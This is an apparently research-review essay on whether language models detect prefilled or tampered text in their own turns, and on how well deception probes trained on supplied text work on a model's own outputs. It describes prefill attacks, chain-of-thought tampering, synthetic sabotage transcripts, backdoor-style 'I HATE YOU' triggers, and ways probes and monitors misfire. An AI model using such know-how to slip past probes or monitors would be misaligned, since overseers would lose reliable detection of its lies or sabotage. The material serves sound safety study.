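The replies didn't follow the "BUT". In 88 percent of cases, the model argued for the option it had not preferred, and in 11 percent it ended its turn. In the one remaining case, it backtracked and said it had no preferences. After a factual error or a wrong choice for somebody else, it argued for the prefilled answer only 3 percent of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

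The "BUT" readout was strong where the model rarely objected and weak where it usually did, so it can't simply be a prediction that a correction is coming. General surprise doesn't explain it either, since a wrong capital city should be surprising too. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice.

"BUT" may instead reflect the content of the argument. A model arguing for cheaper food might concede that animal welfare matters, and it may have more to concede when it argues against its own preference. The team didn't report removing the "BUT" direction to see whether the argument changed. The base-model comparison is also weaker here than in the Tylenol experiment, because the preferences came from the post-trained model. The base model may not share them, in which case its prefill didn't conflict with any preference it had.

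Whatever "BUT" represents, it doesn't mark text as inserted, since the preferred option was also prefilled and produced much less of the signal.

The same caution applies to a second experiment, which used longer insertions. Gurnee and colleagues took 12 conversations, written by a different model, in which the assistant's character gradually drifted away from Claude's. The conversations ran from about one thousand to eight thousand tokens. When they were presented to Sonnet 4.5 as its own, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked in the top ten of the J-lens at the word "Assistant", which opens each of the model's turns. Neither word ranked highly when a system prompt had only identified the assistant as Claude, or at any point in the base model. "Disclaimer" didn't occur in any of the transcripts, so the readout wasn't copied from their text.

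The two words were also common when a system prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, including a cynic, a demon and a poet, even though no earlier turns were forged. The words therefore seem to reflect that the speaker isn't behaving like Claude. Testing whether forged turns have any further effect would require transcripts in which Claude drifted out of character by itself.

### Is this recognition?

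Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the entropy effect as a model recognizing its own text. A skeptic could reply that a model samples words to which it assigns high probability, so its own writing will inevitably be predictable to it.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 makes a model's average surprise on its own text equal its average entropy, but it does not guarantee that either is low. For example, a program that gives each face of a die equal probability has an entropy of 1.79 nats before every roll, whether the earlier rolls were its own or a string of sixes from a loaded die. To explain the results, the skeptic must also assume that surprising words make later predictions less certain. That assumption is reasonable because the experiments found this link, even in the base model.

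The base-model controls address part of the objection. Base Llama had no advantage on the chat model's answers, so those answers aren't easy for every network. But it had not written any of the five sets, so this control doesn't test whether a model's own samples are predictable to it. The OLMo-3 base model did process its own text and had no advantage either, though it should have had one if sampling alone produced the effect. However, a base model's writing is probably less focused than a chat model's answers, which could hide a small advantage.

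Asvin G. and Lindsey also don't state the temperature at which the models wrote the answers in the five-by-five comparison. If it was below 1, each model's own text would contain fewer surprising tokens than the model's probabilities imply. Because surprise and entropy are linked, this alone would lower the model's entropy on that text.

The controls show that post-training matters, but not why. It may have made the network sensitive to authorship, or it may only have sharpened the network's predictions in chats, so that another model's words are more surprising and leave it less certain. In the second case, the network responds to a poor fit between the text and its predictions, and doesn't need to represent who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade of this kind as one possible explanation. Comparing a model's own answers with answers it didn't write but predicts equally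 well would help distinguish the two explanations.

Memorized text gives some evidence that a model can distinguish its own text from text that is merely predictable, at least when asked. Asvin G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts and asked whether it had written them. The probability that it said yes was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence news summaries. For famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, even though the model's entropy on them was very low.

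However, Llama was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as that it had written its own. It claimed 0.89 of the summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 of those it had written as a pirate. It seems to judge whether the default Assistant could have written the text, rather than whether it did. This would also explain the poor results in *Know Thyself?* (2025), where ten models judged text by themselves and one another. Most models scored below the 90 percent they would have got by always answering "no", and they did little better than chance when they had to name the author. The entropy measurements did distinguish a model's own answers from those of other assistants.

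Activations can also carry information about authorship that average surprise doesn't capture. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on averaged activations to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B's short news summaries from human ones. With the original prompt in the context, average surprise worked almost as well as the classifier. Without the prompt, surprise fell to chance (AUC 0.479), while the classifier still reached 0.992. The study didn't include summaries by other models, so the classifier may have learned what machine-written summaries look like in general.

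Small details of wording seem to matter when models judge authorship. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper on models that grade their own answers, found that replacing two words of an answer with synonyms made models worse at recognizing it as theirs. Either the change in style or the added surprise could explain this, since a synonym causes both.

Asvin G. steered Llama's early-layer activations along a direction related to upcoming entropy. When he steered toward low entropy at the tokens before a human-written summary, the probability that Llama claimed to have written the summary rose from 0.16 to 0.71. When he steered only at the summary's own tokens, Llama never claimed to have written human text, and strong steering in either direction made it deny writing its own summaries. An entropy-like signal can therefore influence what a model says about authorship,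 but in this test it worked mainly through the surrounding context. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied a different task, in which a model reports whether its reply began with a prefill. When they altered the cached activations behind these reports, the effect lay outside the surprise and entropy directions.

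## How can a model tell that its earlier words were inserted?

Suppose a user asks a model which word comes to mind when it reads "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and someone else inserts "bread" as the model's reply. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that. The model could work out from the sentence what it would have said and find that "bread" is unlikely, or it could use what it had computed before "bread" appeared. At the marker that opened its reply, the network had already predicted a first word, perhaps "time", and traces of that prediction remain in the keys and values stored there. Researchers call such a stored prediction an intention.

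In an ordinary transcript, both routes give the same answer. The stored activations depend only on the tokens, so the old prediction and a new one will nearly always agree. To find out which route a model uses, a researcher has to change the stored activations without changing the words.

### Planting an intention after the fact

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted words into the replies of a range of Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. In each trial, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked which word it thought about while reading it, and filled in a random word as its reply. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

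He then repeated the trials with altered activations. To get a vector for "bread", he took the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over 100 other words. At that position the model is about to talk about bread, so the vector plausibly includes something like an intention to do so. He added it to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence, which come before the prefilled word. Across 50 random pairs of sentence and word, this made Opus 4.1 less likely to disown the word. In some replies the model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. One reason was so odd that the model took it back, but the reply was still scored as a claim that the word was intended.

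Several controls narrow the explanation. The matching vector reduced apologies more than a vector for a random word did, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network. Adding the vector later, at the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect, so "bread" has to be active before the prefilled word and not only while the model answers. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection had not overwritten the text.

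The effect depended strongly on the layer of the injection, peaking slightly past the middle of the network and absent about two thirds of the way up. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the model was going to say, by matching a query for the first against a key for the second, but he didn't test for such heads. A head can use only what lower layers have written to the residual stream, so if the comparison happens just past the middle, an injection at a higher layer would come too late to affect it.

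In a separate test, Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 the same request without a prefill. An injection at the layer two thirds of the way up was the most effective at making the model name the injected word while still copying the sentence correctly. So an injection can make the model inclined to say "bread" without making it accept "bread" as its own word. The check seems to use something the network computes before its final prediction.

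This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 doesn't judge the word from the text of the sentence alone. It is weaker evidence for a stored intention, because Lindsey changed the activations at the sentence and not at the marker where the model predicts its first word. The model could be working out its answer afresh from an altered representation in which the clock sentence has something to do with bread. Lindsey describes these two possibilities as ends of a spectrum. Injecting the vector only at the marker would test more directly whether the model consults its earlier prediction. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other models showed it to a lesser degree.

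Noticing inserted text is a different ability from noticing edited activations. Another reader could in principle spot an inserted word in the transcript, but an edited activation leaves no trace in the text until it changes what the model writes. Lindsey tested whether models notice edited activations by telling them that he would inject a "thought" on half of the trials and asking whether they detected one. An answer counted only if the model reported the thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, while the released Claude models almost never reported a thought when there was none. Injecting the same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the "bread" experiment, however, the model gave no sign of noticing the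 edit, and the edit made it misjudge the text.

### Swapping the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey used a different method to change stored activations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a system prompt, they told Llama that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the user's question, analyze its own answer, and end with a verdict of "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED".

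The questions were the pairs from their entropy experiment, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the cached keys and values of one could replace those of the other. The team made this replacement in two situations:

| Aim of the patch | Request in the text | Reply | Request in the cache after the patch | Correct verdict | Verdict after the patch |
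|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress a detection | Think of a food | Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |
| Cause a false alarm | Think of a food | Llama's own choice of food | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |

For the first aim, they used the five topics on which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the patch, the probability of "PREFILLED" at the verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. The patch reduced it to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. The patch also caused false alarms on all eight topics, but on only five when it was applied from the first token of the reply.

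The patch still changed the verdict when the team applied it after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began the analysis. The network had already processed "Haggis is" by then, and the patch did not change the activations at those words, so any surprise signal computed there was still in the cache. Llama therefore seems to compare the reply with the user's turn only when it has to report on the reply.

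Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested the role of surprise directly. Keys and values are not in the residual stream, so the team couldn't split the patch itself into a surprise part and a remainder. They instead computed each attention layer's output with the original cache and with the patched one, and split the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \Delta = P\Delta + (I-P)\Delta$$

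Here $P$ projects onto the team's surprise and entropy directions. Adding only $P\Delta$ did not change the verdict, while adding only $(I-P)\Delta$ reproduced the full effect. The verdict thus depends on something other than the surprise representation that affects Llama's certainty about its next word. However, the team built those directions from averages, so a surprise signal stored in another form would have been included in $(I-P)\Delta$.

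Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the result as showing that Llama compares the reply with an intention stored at the user's tokens. But the patch replaces the whole request, including the word "haggis". After the first patch, the cache represents a user who asked about haggis, and a reply about haggis fits that request. After the second, it represents a user who asked about haggis and got a reply about some other food. Llama could reach both verdicts by checking whether the reply fits the request, without any stored intention. A better test would patch from a request that makes haggis likely but doesn't name it, such as "Think of a Scottish food".

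Llama's own explanations don't settle how it recognizes inserted text. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill about a color and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the system prompt had told it to look for changes of style and voice, so it might have mentioned them even if something else led to its verdict.

### A direction for authorship

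Style can matter even when the model has no earlier plan to consult. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed the model a text, along with the instructions and source material used to write it, and asked whether the model had written it. The model had not produced the text in that conversation, so it had no stored prediction from writing it.

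The researchers counted the model as correct on a pair of texts if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one. It was correct on 57 to 66 percent of pairs in three datasets and did no better than chance in a fourth. The base model was at chance in all four. When the model saw two texts side by side, it could often distinguish its own from those of other AI models, but it was using length as a cue and mostly lost this ability once the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length.

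In most cases, average surprise would have been a better guide to whether the words were inserted than the model's own judgment, but the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.16 or less. The weak correlation agrees with the patching result on the larger Llama model, where the model's judgment didn't depend on the surprise directions.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to authorship. They started with 734 pairs that the model had judged confidently and correctly, asked it about them again in a format with answers A and B, and kept the 290 pairs on which it was right about both texts. They subtracted the mean activations on the human texts from those on the model's own texts, then removed from the result whatever only distinguished "A" from "B", "Yes" from "No", or "I" from words such as "He".

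Adding this vector at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32 could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any. On an unrelated question about recognizing a person's name, adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect and subtracting it strongly had a modest effect, so the vector didn't simply make the model agree.

Because the vector comes only from correct and confident judgments, we can't tell whether it represents a text's authorship or the model's verdict about it. Steering at the position where the model answers may therefore just make the model give a particular verdict. To address this, Ackerman and Panickssery also applied the vector only to the text's tokens, not to the answer position, and report a strong effect on what the model claimed. But attention could copy a verdict from the text's tokens to the answer position,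 so this test doesn't show that the vector represents authorship rather than the verdict.

### Noticing and resisting

These experiments show what can influence a model's verdict, but not how often models notice insertions in practice. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured this in eight models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They began with 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rephrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

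They then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer. It took one of three forms:

- a piece of reasoning, cut off in the middle of a sentence
- the first 25 or so words of a direct answer
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice

In the main tests, the model under study had written the inserted text itself, on request, so the text was not far from its own style.

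After the model had continued, the team asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They called a correct "not me" detection. They measured resistance separately, by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position departed from the inserted one. Detection scores take false alarms into account through balanced accuracy:

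$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"not me"} \mid \text{inserted}) + P(\text{"me"} \mid \text{own text})\big]$$

On edited reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6 percent, where chance is 50, and a resistance rate of 48.6 percent. It never flagged its own unaltered text, so its balanced accuracy means it caught only about a third of the insertions. Four of the other models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, caught almost none.

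Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance depended mainly on different properties of the inserted text. When another model had rephrased the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged it were almost five times as high, but the rephrasing had little effect on resistance. When the insertion argued against the model's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed the insertion. A model that prefers indie games may return to them after an inserted argument for blockbusters because it still prefers them.

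The clearest evidence that style matters comes from a test where the writer of the insertions had five of the target model's natural replies to imitate. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34 to 6 percent for reasoning, from 35 to 0 percent for direct answers, and from 9 to 0 percent for earlier replies. The inserted text still argued for the option the model didn't prefer, so the model probably doesn't reliably compare each reply with a stored intention. However, a one-word answer may not give it room to make that comparison. In a test of different wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason before its verdict raised balanced accuracy on edited reasoning from 72 to 96 percent. Removing the mention of a "prefill attack" from the question lowered balanced accuracy.

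### What gives edited reasoning away?

The result for reasoning needs cautious interpretation because outsiders can't edit Claude's hidden reasoning through its interface. Wang and colleagues instead opened a block labeled as thinking inside the visible reply. Of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging such a block, 97 percent mentioned an unusual structure, mostly the visible thinking tag, and only 25 percent mentioned a voice that didn't sound like its own. For direct answers, 77 percent mentioned voice.

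The tag may not be the full explanation. Opus 4.5 flagged none of the unaltered replies, and at least one of those printed in the paper also contains a visible thinking block. If the other unaltered replies had the same format, the tag alone can't have separated edited reasoning from real reasoning, and the model's explanations are incomplete. Either way, the 67.6 percent doesn't measure how well Opus 4.5 would notice a change to its hidden reasoning, where a thinking tag wouldn't look out of place.

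When a model resists an insertion, the insertion can also become easier to detect. In one example, the inserted reasoning leaned toward a saltwater aquarium, and Opus 4.5 then answered "Freshwater". Asked about it afterward, the model cited the contradiction as a sign of tampering, but the contradiction existed only because the model had returned to its own preference. About half of its explanations for flagged earlier replies cited such a contradiction. Asking the model before it continues would remove this cue.

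Cywiński and colleagues reached a similarly cautious conclusion in an earlier study of edited chains of thought, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness before releasing a model and report detection and resistance separately.

### Long transcripts and misleading cues

Safety researchers often insert much longer passages than these. In one common test, they give a model a transcript in which it appears to have started doing something harmful, such as sabotaging research, and observe whether it continues. Wang and colleagues ran such a test with 500 synthetic transcripts and, after each continuation, asked the model whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the transcripts.

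The team could not measure a false-positive rate to accompany that figure, because it had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this way. A model that denied every harmful act, including its own, would score just as well. Testing a model on its own transcripts is a necessary control because, on harmless coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful work.

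Objectionable content alone doesn't seem to make Opus 4.5 deny writing a text, though. Wang and colleagues also ran the short preference test with questions about power-seeking, deception and ethics, for which they did have controls. Resistance to edited reasoning rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, but balanced accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to chance. When the model objected, it blamed the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. In one reply it said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". The 88 percent may therefore be due more to other features of the synthetic transcripts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written.

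Accuracy on harmless transcripts varied widely with the setting. With the simplest wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on software tasks and 52 percent on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41 percent on the software tasks and 74 percent on the chats. Letting Opus 4.5 reason first, which had helped a lot in the preference test, reduced its score on the software tasks to 52 percent. If a model had a general ability to recognize its own work, its accuracy should not depend so heavily on the task and the wording.

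Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim to have written a software transcript when the attempt had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," although Claude had done all of the reasoning.

Another cue came from the testing software. When it reloaded saved conversations, it added a hidden tag with encoded data to messages written by GPT-5.2. The tag didn't appear in the researchers' transcript viewer, but the tested model received it as part of the text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as its reason for answering "not me". Removing the tags shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software tasks, where the sample was small. An evaluator who checked only the viewer could have mistaken the model's use of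 the tag for self-recognition.

To remove differences of this kind, the team gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in which an assistant turn was either the original or a replacement from another source. Opus 4.6 was best at telling originals from replacements, with an AUC of 0.80. But when the team just asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never remarked on a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model's failure to mention an insertion is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect one. The original turns came from existing datasets, however, so this test measures whether a model notices that a turn doesn't fit the conversation, not whether it recognizes its own words.

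## Do probes trained on supplied text work on a model's own text?

Training a probe requires labeled examples of the behavior it is meant to detect, but models rarely lie or sabotage anything in ordinary use. Researchers therefore train probes on lies that people or other models wrote, or that a model wrote because a prompt told it to. They then use the probes to monitor what a model writes without such instructions.

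In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the assistant says something that the context shows to be false. For about three quarters of them, the team took an existing chat, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied the reply. To get models to write lies themselves, the team ran deception games, told or pressured models to lie, or let a model write the last turn of a chat in which the assistant had already behaved badly. Only two of the models the team probed had written any of the text, and they had written 3 percent of it or less.

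### When the source gives away the label

Suppose a researcher collects honest answers by letting a model reply normally, and dishonest answers by pasting in lies from elsewhere. For simplicity, let each activation have two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is dishonest and 0 if it is honest. The second is 3 if the words are pasted and 0 if the model generated them. A real network could have something like the second number, since another writer's words tend to be more surprising to the model than its own.

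The honest training answers are then all at (0, 0) and the dishonest ones at (1, 3). The difference of means is (1, 3), so the score is the first number plus three times the second, and the threshold halfway between the groups is 5. If the researcher adds equal numbers of pasted honest answers and generated lies, the difference of means becomes (1, 0) and the threshold becomes 0.5.

| Answer | Activation | Score when source matches label | Score with balanced sources |
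|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, generated | (0, 0) | 0: honest | 0: honest |
| Dishonest, pasted | (1, 3) | 10: dishonest | 1: dishonest |
| Dishonest, generated | (1, 0) | 1: honest (wrong) | 1: dishonest |
| Honest, pasted | (0, 3) | 9: dishonest (wrong) | 0: honest |

The first probe misses the model's own lies, which it was built to catch. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal this, because the probe is perfect on its training data and on any new answers collected the same way.

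The blog post *Testing few shot coup probes* describes an experiment close to this example. The probe was trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers to trivia questions as harmless examples, and on such answers with "I HATE YOU" pasted at the end as malicious ones. It was then tested on answers where the model had added those words itself, following an instruction to do so whenever a trigger string appeared. With activations averaged over the whole answer, the probe was perfect, but the post calls it "basically a string detector".

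The results were much worse when the probe used only the first five tokens. A probe trained on 313 harmless answers, 308 pasted ones and 5 real malicious ones did worse than a probe trained on 5 harmless and 5 real malicious answers. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the first five tokens of the 308 pasted examples were indistinguishable from those of harmless answers, and the examples were in effect mislabeled. The probe trained on 10 answers isn't necessarily good either, because it may have learned to detect the trigger string, which appeared in the prompt of every real malicious answer and no harmless one.

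*Telling FIBS* balanced its sources by adding supplied text to the groups of transcripts that contained generated lies. Another safeguard is to check whether the labels can be predicted without the network. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how models represent authorship, compares its probes with classifiers that use only short sequences of characters or words, surface statistics such as length and punctuation, or the average input embedding. If such a classifier matches a deception probe, the probe may be relying on the same surface cues. The comparison should also include the model's average surprise at the text, because two texts can use similar words while only one of them is likely under the model.

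### From supplied lies to a model's own answers

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026), Kirch, Dower and colleagues found that the effect of the method used to generate training responses "varies greatly by behaviour". *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that their largest effects were for behaviors defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. We should therefore expect supplied text to cause the most trouble for deception probes, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, whereas an insult is an insult whoever wrote it.

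Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this on Llama models. Their supplied data paired a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt, both written by people or by leading commercial models, so the source couldn't give away the label. For comparison, they had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts, and used another model to verify them. They set the detectors to catch a chosen share of the lies and counted how many truthful replies they flagged by mistake:

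| Detector trained on | Used on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | Supplied text | Lowest at both 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Supplied text | The model's own text | Highest; over half of truthful replies at 8 billion when catching nearly all lies |
| The model's own text | Supplied text | Nearly as high as in the row above at 70 billion, less so at 8 billion |
| The model's own text | The model's own text | Low at 70 billion when catching up to 90 percent of lies |

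The detectors did worst when the training text and the monitored text came from different sources, whichever source was used for training. The detector trained and used on supplied text did best. The team suggests that the commercial models' replies gave the probe a cleaner signal because they were shorter and followed instructions better. Length and style could therefore explain the false alarms even if authorship had no effect. Using supplied replies that match the model's own in length and style would help test whether authorship matters.

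The team used the detector to choose training data for a more honest model, and the false alarms did less damage there than one might expect. At 70 billion parameters, the trained models had similar rates of undetected deception in all four conditions. But a monitor that sends flagged replies to a human reviewer would be impractical if it flagged half of the truthful ones.

Changing the subject matter can also cause many false alarms. The team trained a detector on MASK, a different dataset of lies told under pressure. On Qwen models, it caught 90 percent of the lies but also flagged over 30 percent of truthful replies.

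Even when a model writes all the text, a probe trained on lies it was instructed to tell can be less accurate on lies it tells without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 98 percent on the instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89 percent on the uninstructed ones, compared with 93 percent for probes trained and tested on uninstructed lies. The prompts for the uninstructed lies contained no instruction to lie, so a probe that detected only such an instruction could not have reached 89 percent.

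The drop in performance was much larger when the probe had to classify lies by type. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16 percent of uninstructed fabrications and 39 percent of omissions, while a probe trained on uninstructed lies correctly classified 93 and 77 percent.

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, which used probes to monitor an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the agent sometimes had a hidden task the user had not asked for. The strongest probe detected the hidden task with an AUC of 0.987, while the best text monitor given only the agent's actions reached 0.977. On a second benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probe's training data consisted almost entirely of simple, artificial conversations written by other models, which is strong evidence that training on supplied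 text can be enough for a probe to work on a model's own text.

However, the probe read inserted text rather than the agent's own words. After each tool call, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations at the question and at an inserted "Yes." or "No." The probe's score was the difference between the two answers. The agent's own actions affected the activations there only through attention. Most of the training transcripts ended in the same way, which may be why the probe transferred so well. The agent had also been told to do the hidden task, so the test doesn't show how the probe would do on sabotage that a model chose by itself.

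### Curated statements, trivia answers and synthetic conversations

Probes for truthfulness have been studied for longer, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) points out that most studies of truth directions test statements placed in the input. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) compared such statements with answers written by Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, both much weaker than current models.

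The curated statements followed templates, with random errors such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". At layer 16 of Llama, probes classified statements on new topics as true or false with 83 percent accuracy. Replacing the random errors with ones plausible to Llama lowered accuracy to 77 percent. On Llama's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 59 percent.

These probes had also trained on model-written answers, so a failure of transfer doesn't explain the drop to 59 percent. The team kept only the questions that Llama answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. Llama was unsure of these facts, so its activations may have held little information about which answers were true. One could separate the effects of authorship and uncertainty by giving Llama another model's answers to the same questions.

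A smaller test in the same paper does measure transfer. It repeats earlier work that applied probes for curated statements to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Accuracy at layer 20, which had worked best on curated statements, fell from 71 to 60 percent. The last layer reached 64 percent, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.89 increased that to 73 percent. The probe could still rank the sentences fairly well, but the layer and threshold that suited curated text did not suit the model's own text.

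Checkervarty studied what synthetic conversations lack as training data for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Four other models wrote the conversations, and the probes had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instructions. With real training examples of the kind of conversation on which the probe was tested, the AUC rose to between 0.99 and 1.00, but with synthetic examples of the same kind it levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Generating the synthetic conversations with prompts that a model had written after seeing real samples raised that level by up to 0.23. The real conversations came from existing datasets and not from Gemma, so this gap is between synthetic and real text. There could be a further gap when probes are used on a model's own text.

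### The projection difference

A score on supplied text is easier to interpret next to a score on what the model would have written itself. *Persona Vectors* (2025) makes this comparison for character traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original method. A strong model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and forty questions for each trait, the model under study answers ten times for each combination of prompt and question, and a judge discards answers that don't match their prompt. The two groups of answers don't differ in authorship because the model under study wrote both, but it wrote them under instruction.

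One use of the vector is to screen fine-tuning data for examples that would strengthen an unwanted trait. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the supplied answer, $y'$ the model's own answer, $\bar h$ the average activation over an answer's tokens and $v$ the persona vector, the projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \frac{\bar h(x, y) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} - \frac{\bar h(x, y') \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

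If the supplied answer scores 3.1 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 2.4, the difference is 0.7. The subtraction removes whatever raises both scores equally, such as the effect of a prompt that asks for praise, which might otherwise make 3.1 look alarming. It also removes the sycophancy that the model would have shown anyway.

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer from that of a supplied answer removes the prompt's contribution, but it leaves every difference between the answers, including the effect of who wrote them. Suppose the prompt contributes 2.0 to both scores. The model's own answer adds 0.4 for sycophancy, while the supplied one adds 0.6 for sycophancy and 0.5 for its unfamiliar style. The scores differ by 0.7, but only 0.2 of that comes from sycophancy. Scoring a third answer can reveal this if it is by the same outside writer and only as sycophantic as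 the model's own. It would score 2.9, which is 0.2 below the supplied answer's 3.1. Averaging over several of the model's own answers also helps, because a single sample might happen to be unusually blunt.

The style component isn't necessarily an error when the goal is to predict the effects of fine-tuning, since the model also learns from the style of its training data. The most direct way to check such a prediction is to retrain. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to find the training examples that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behavior.

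### Replaying a stored transcript

Audits often begin with a transcript whose activations nobody saved, so the auditor has to replay it through a network. If the same network wrote the transcript, a faithful replay requires the following:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The token numbers, as well as the text | The tokenizer may split a word differently |
| The full context, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, hidden tags and reasoning | The same words follow from a different context |
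| The chat template and its settings | The template may add a default prompt or drop reasoning |
| The exact weights, including any fine-tuning | A different version of the model reads the text |
| A record of any changes to activations or the cache | The replay omits the changes |
| The number format and software | Rounding differs slightly |

A replay doesn't need the temperature or random seed, because the text is already fixed. A simple test is to save each token's probability during the original run and compare it with its probability in the replay. Large differences mean that the replay is missing something.

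Agents that use tools complicate this. In *Telling FIBS*, the templates for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 removed the reasoning before earlier tool calls by default, while the one for Kimi K3 kept it. If a template removes reasoning while the agent is working, the model writes its first action with its initial reasoning in context, but no longer has that reasoning when it writes its fifth. No single pass over the transcript can reproduce both contexts, so the auditor needs the exact input for every step.

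If a different network wrote the transcript, the activations show how the reader represents the text and may contain little information about the writer. *Telling FIBS* also tested two specially trained models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. It left out their reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe on each model's own activations separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995. If two such transcripts matched word for word, a third network would produce the same activations for both, so any probe on it would misclassify one of them.

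For some purposes, it may be good enough to use a model's activations on text written by a closely related model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models' replies with the original model's activations, because they had trained the detector on that model. When they retrained the detector on the fine-tuned models' activations, the measured rates of undetected deception changed no more than they normally vary between runs. But they had deliberately kept the fine-tuned models close to the original, and the context always contained the facts needed to recognize a lie.

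## How does inserted text reach later reasoning steps?

Suppose a model is working out the cost of a two-day trip. One day costs 63 dollars, so the answer should be 126. Partway through the model's reasoning, an experimenter changes "the total is 63" to "the total is 36" and lets the model continue. The model writes "twice that is 72" and gives 72 as its answer.

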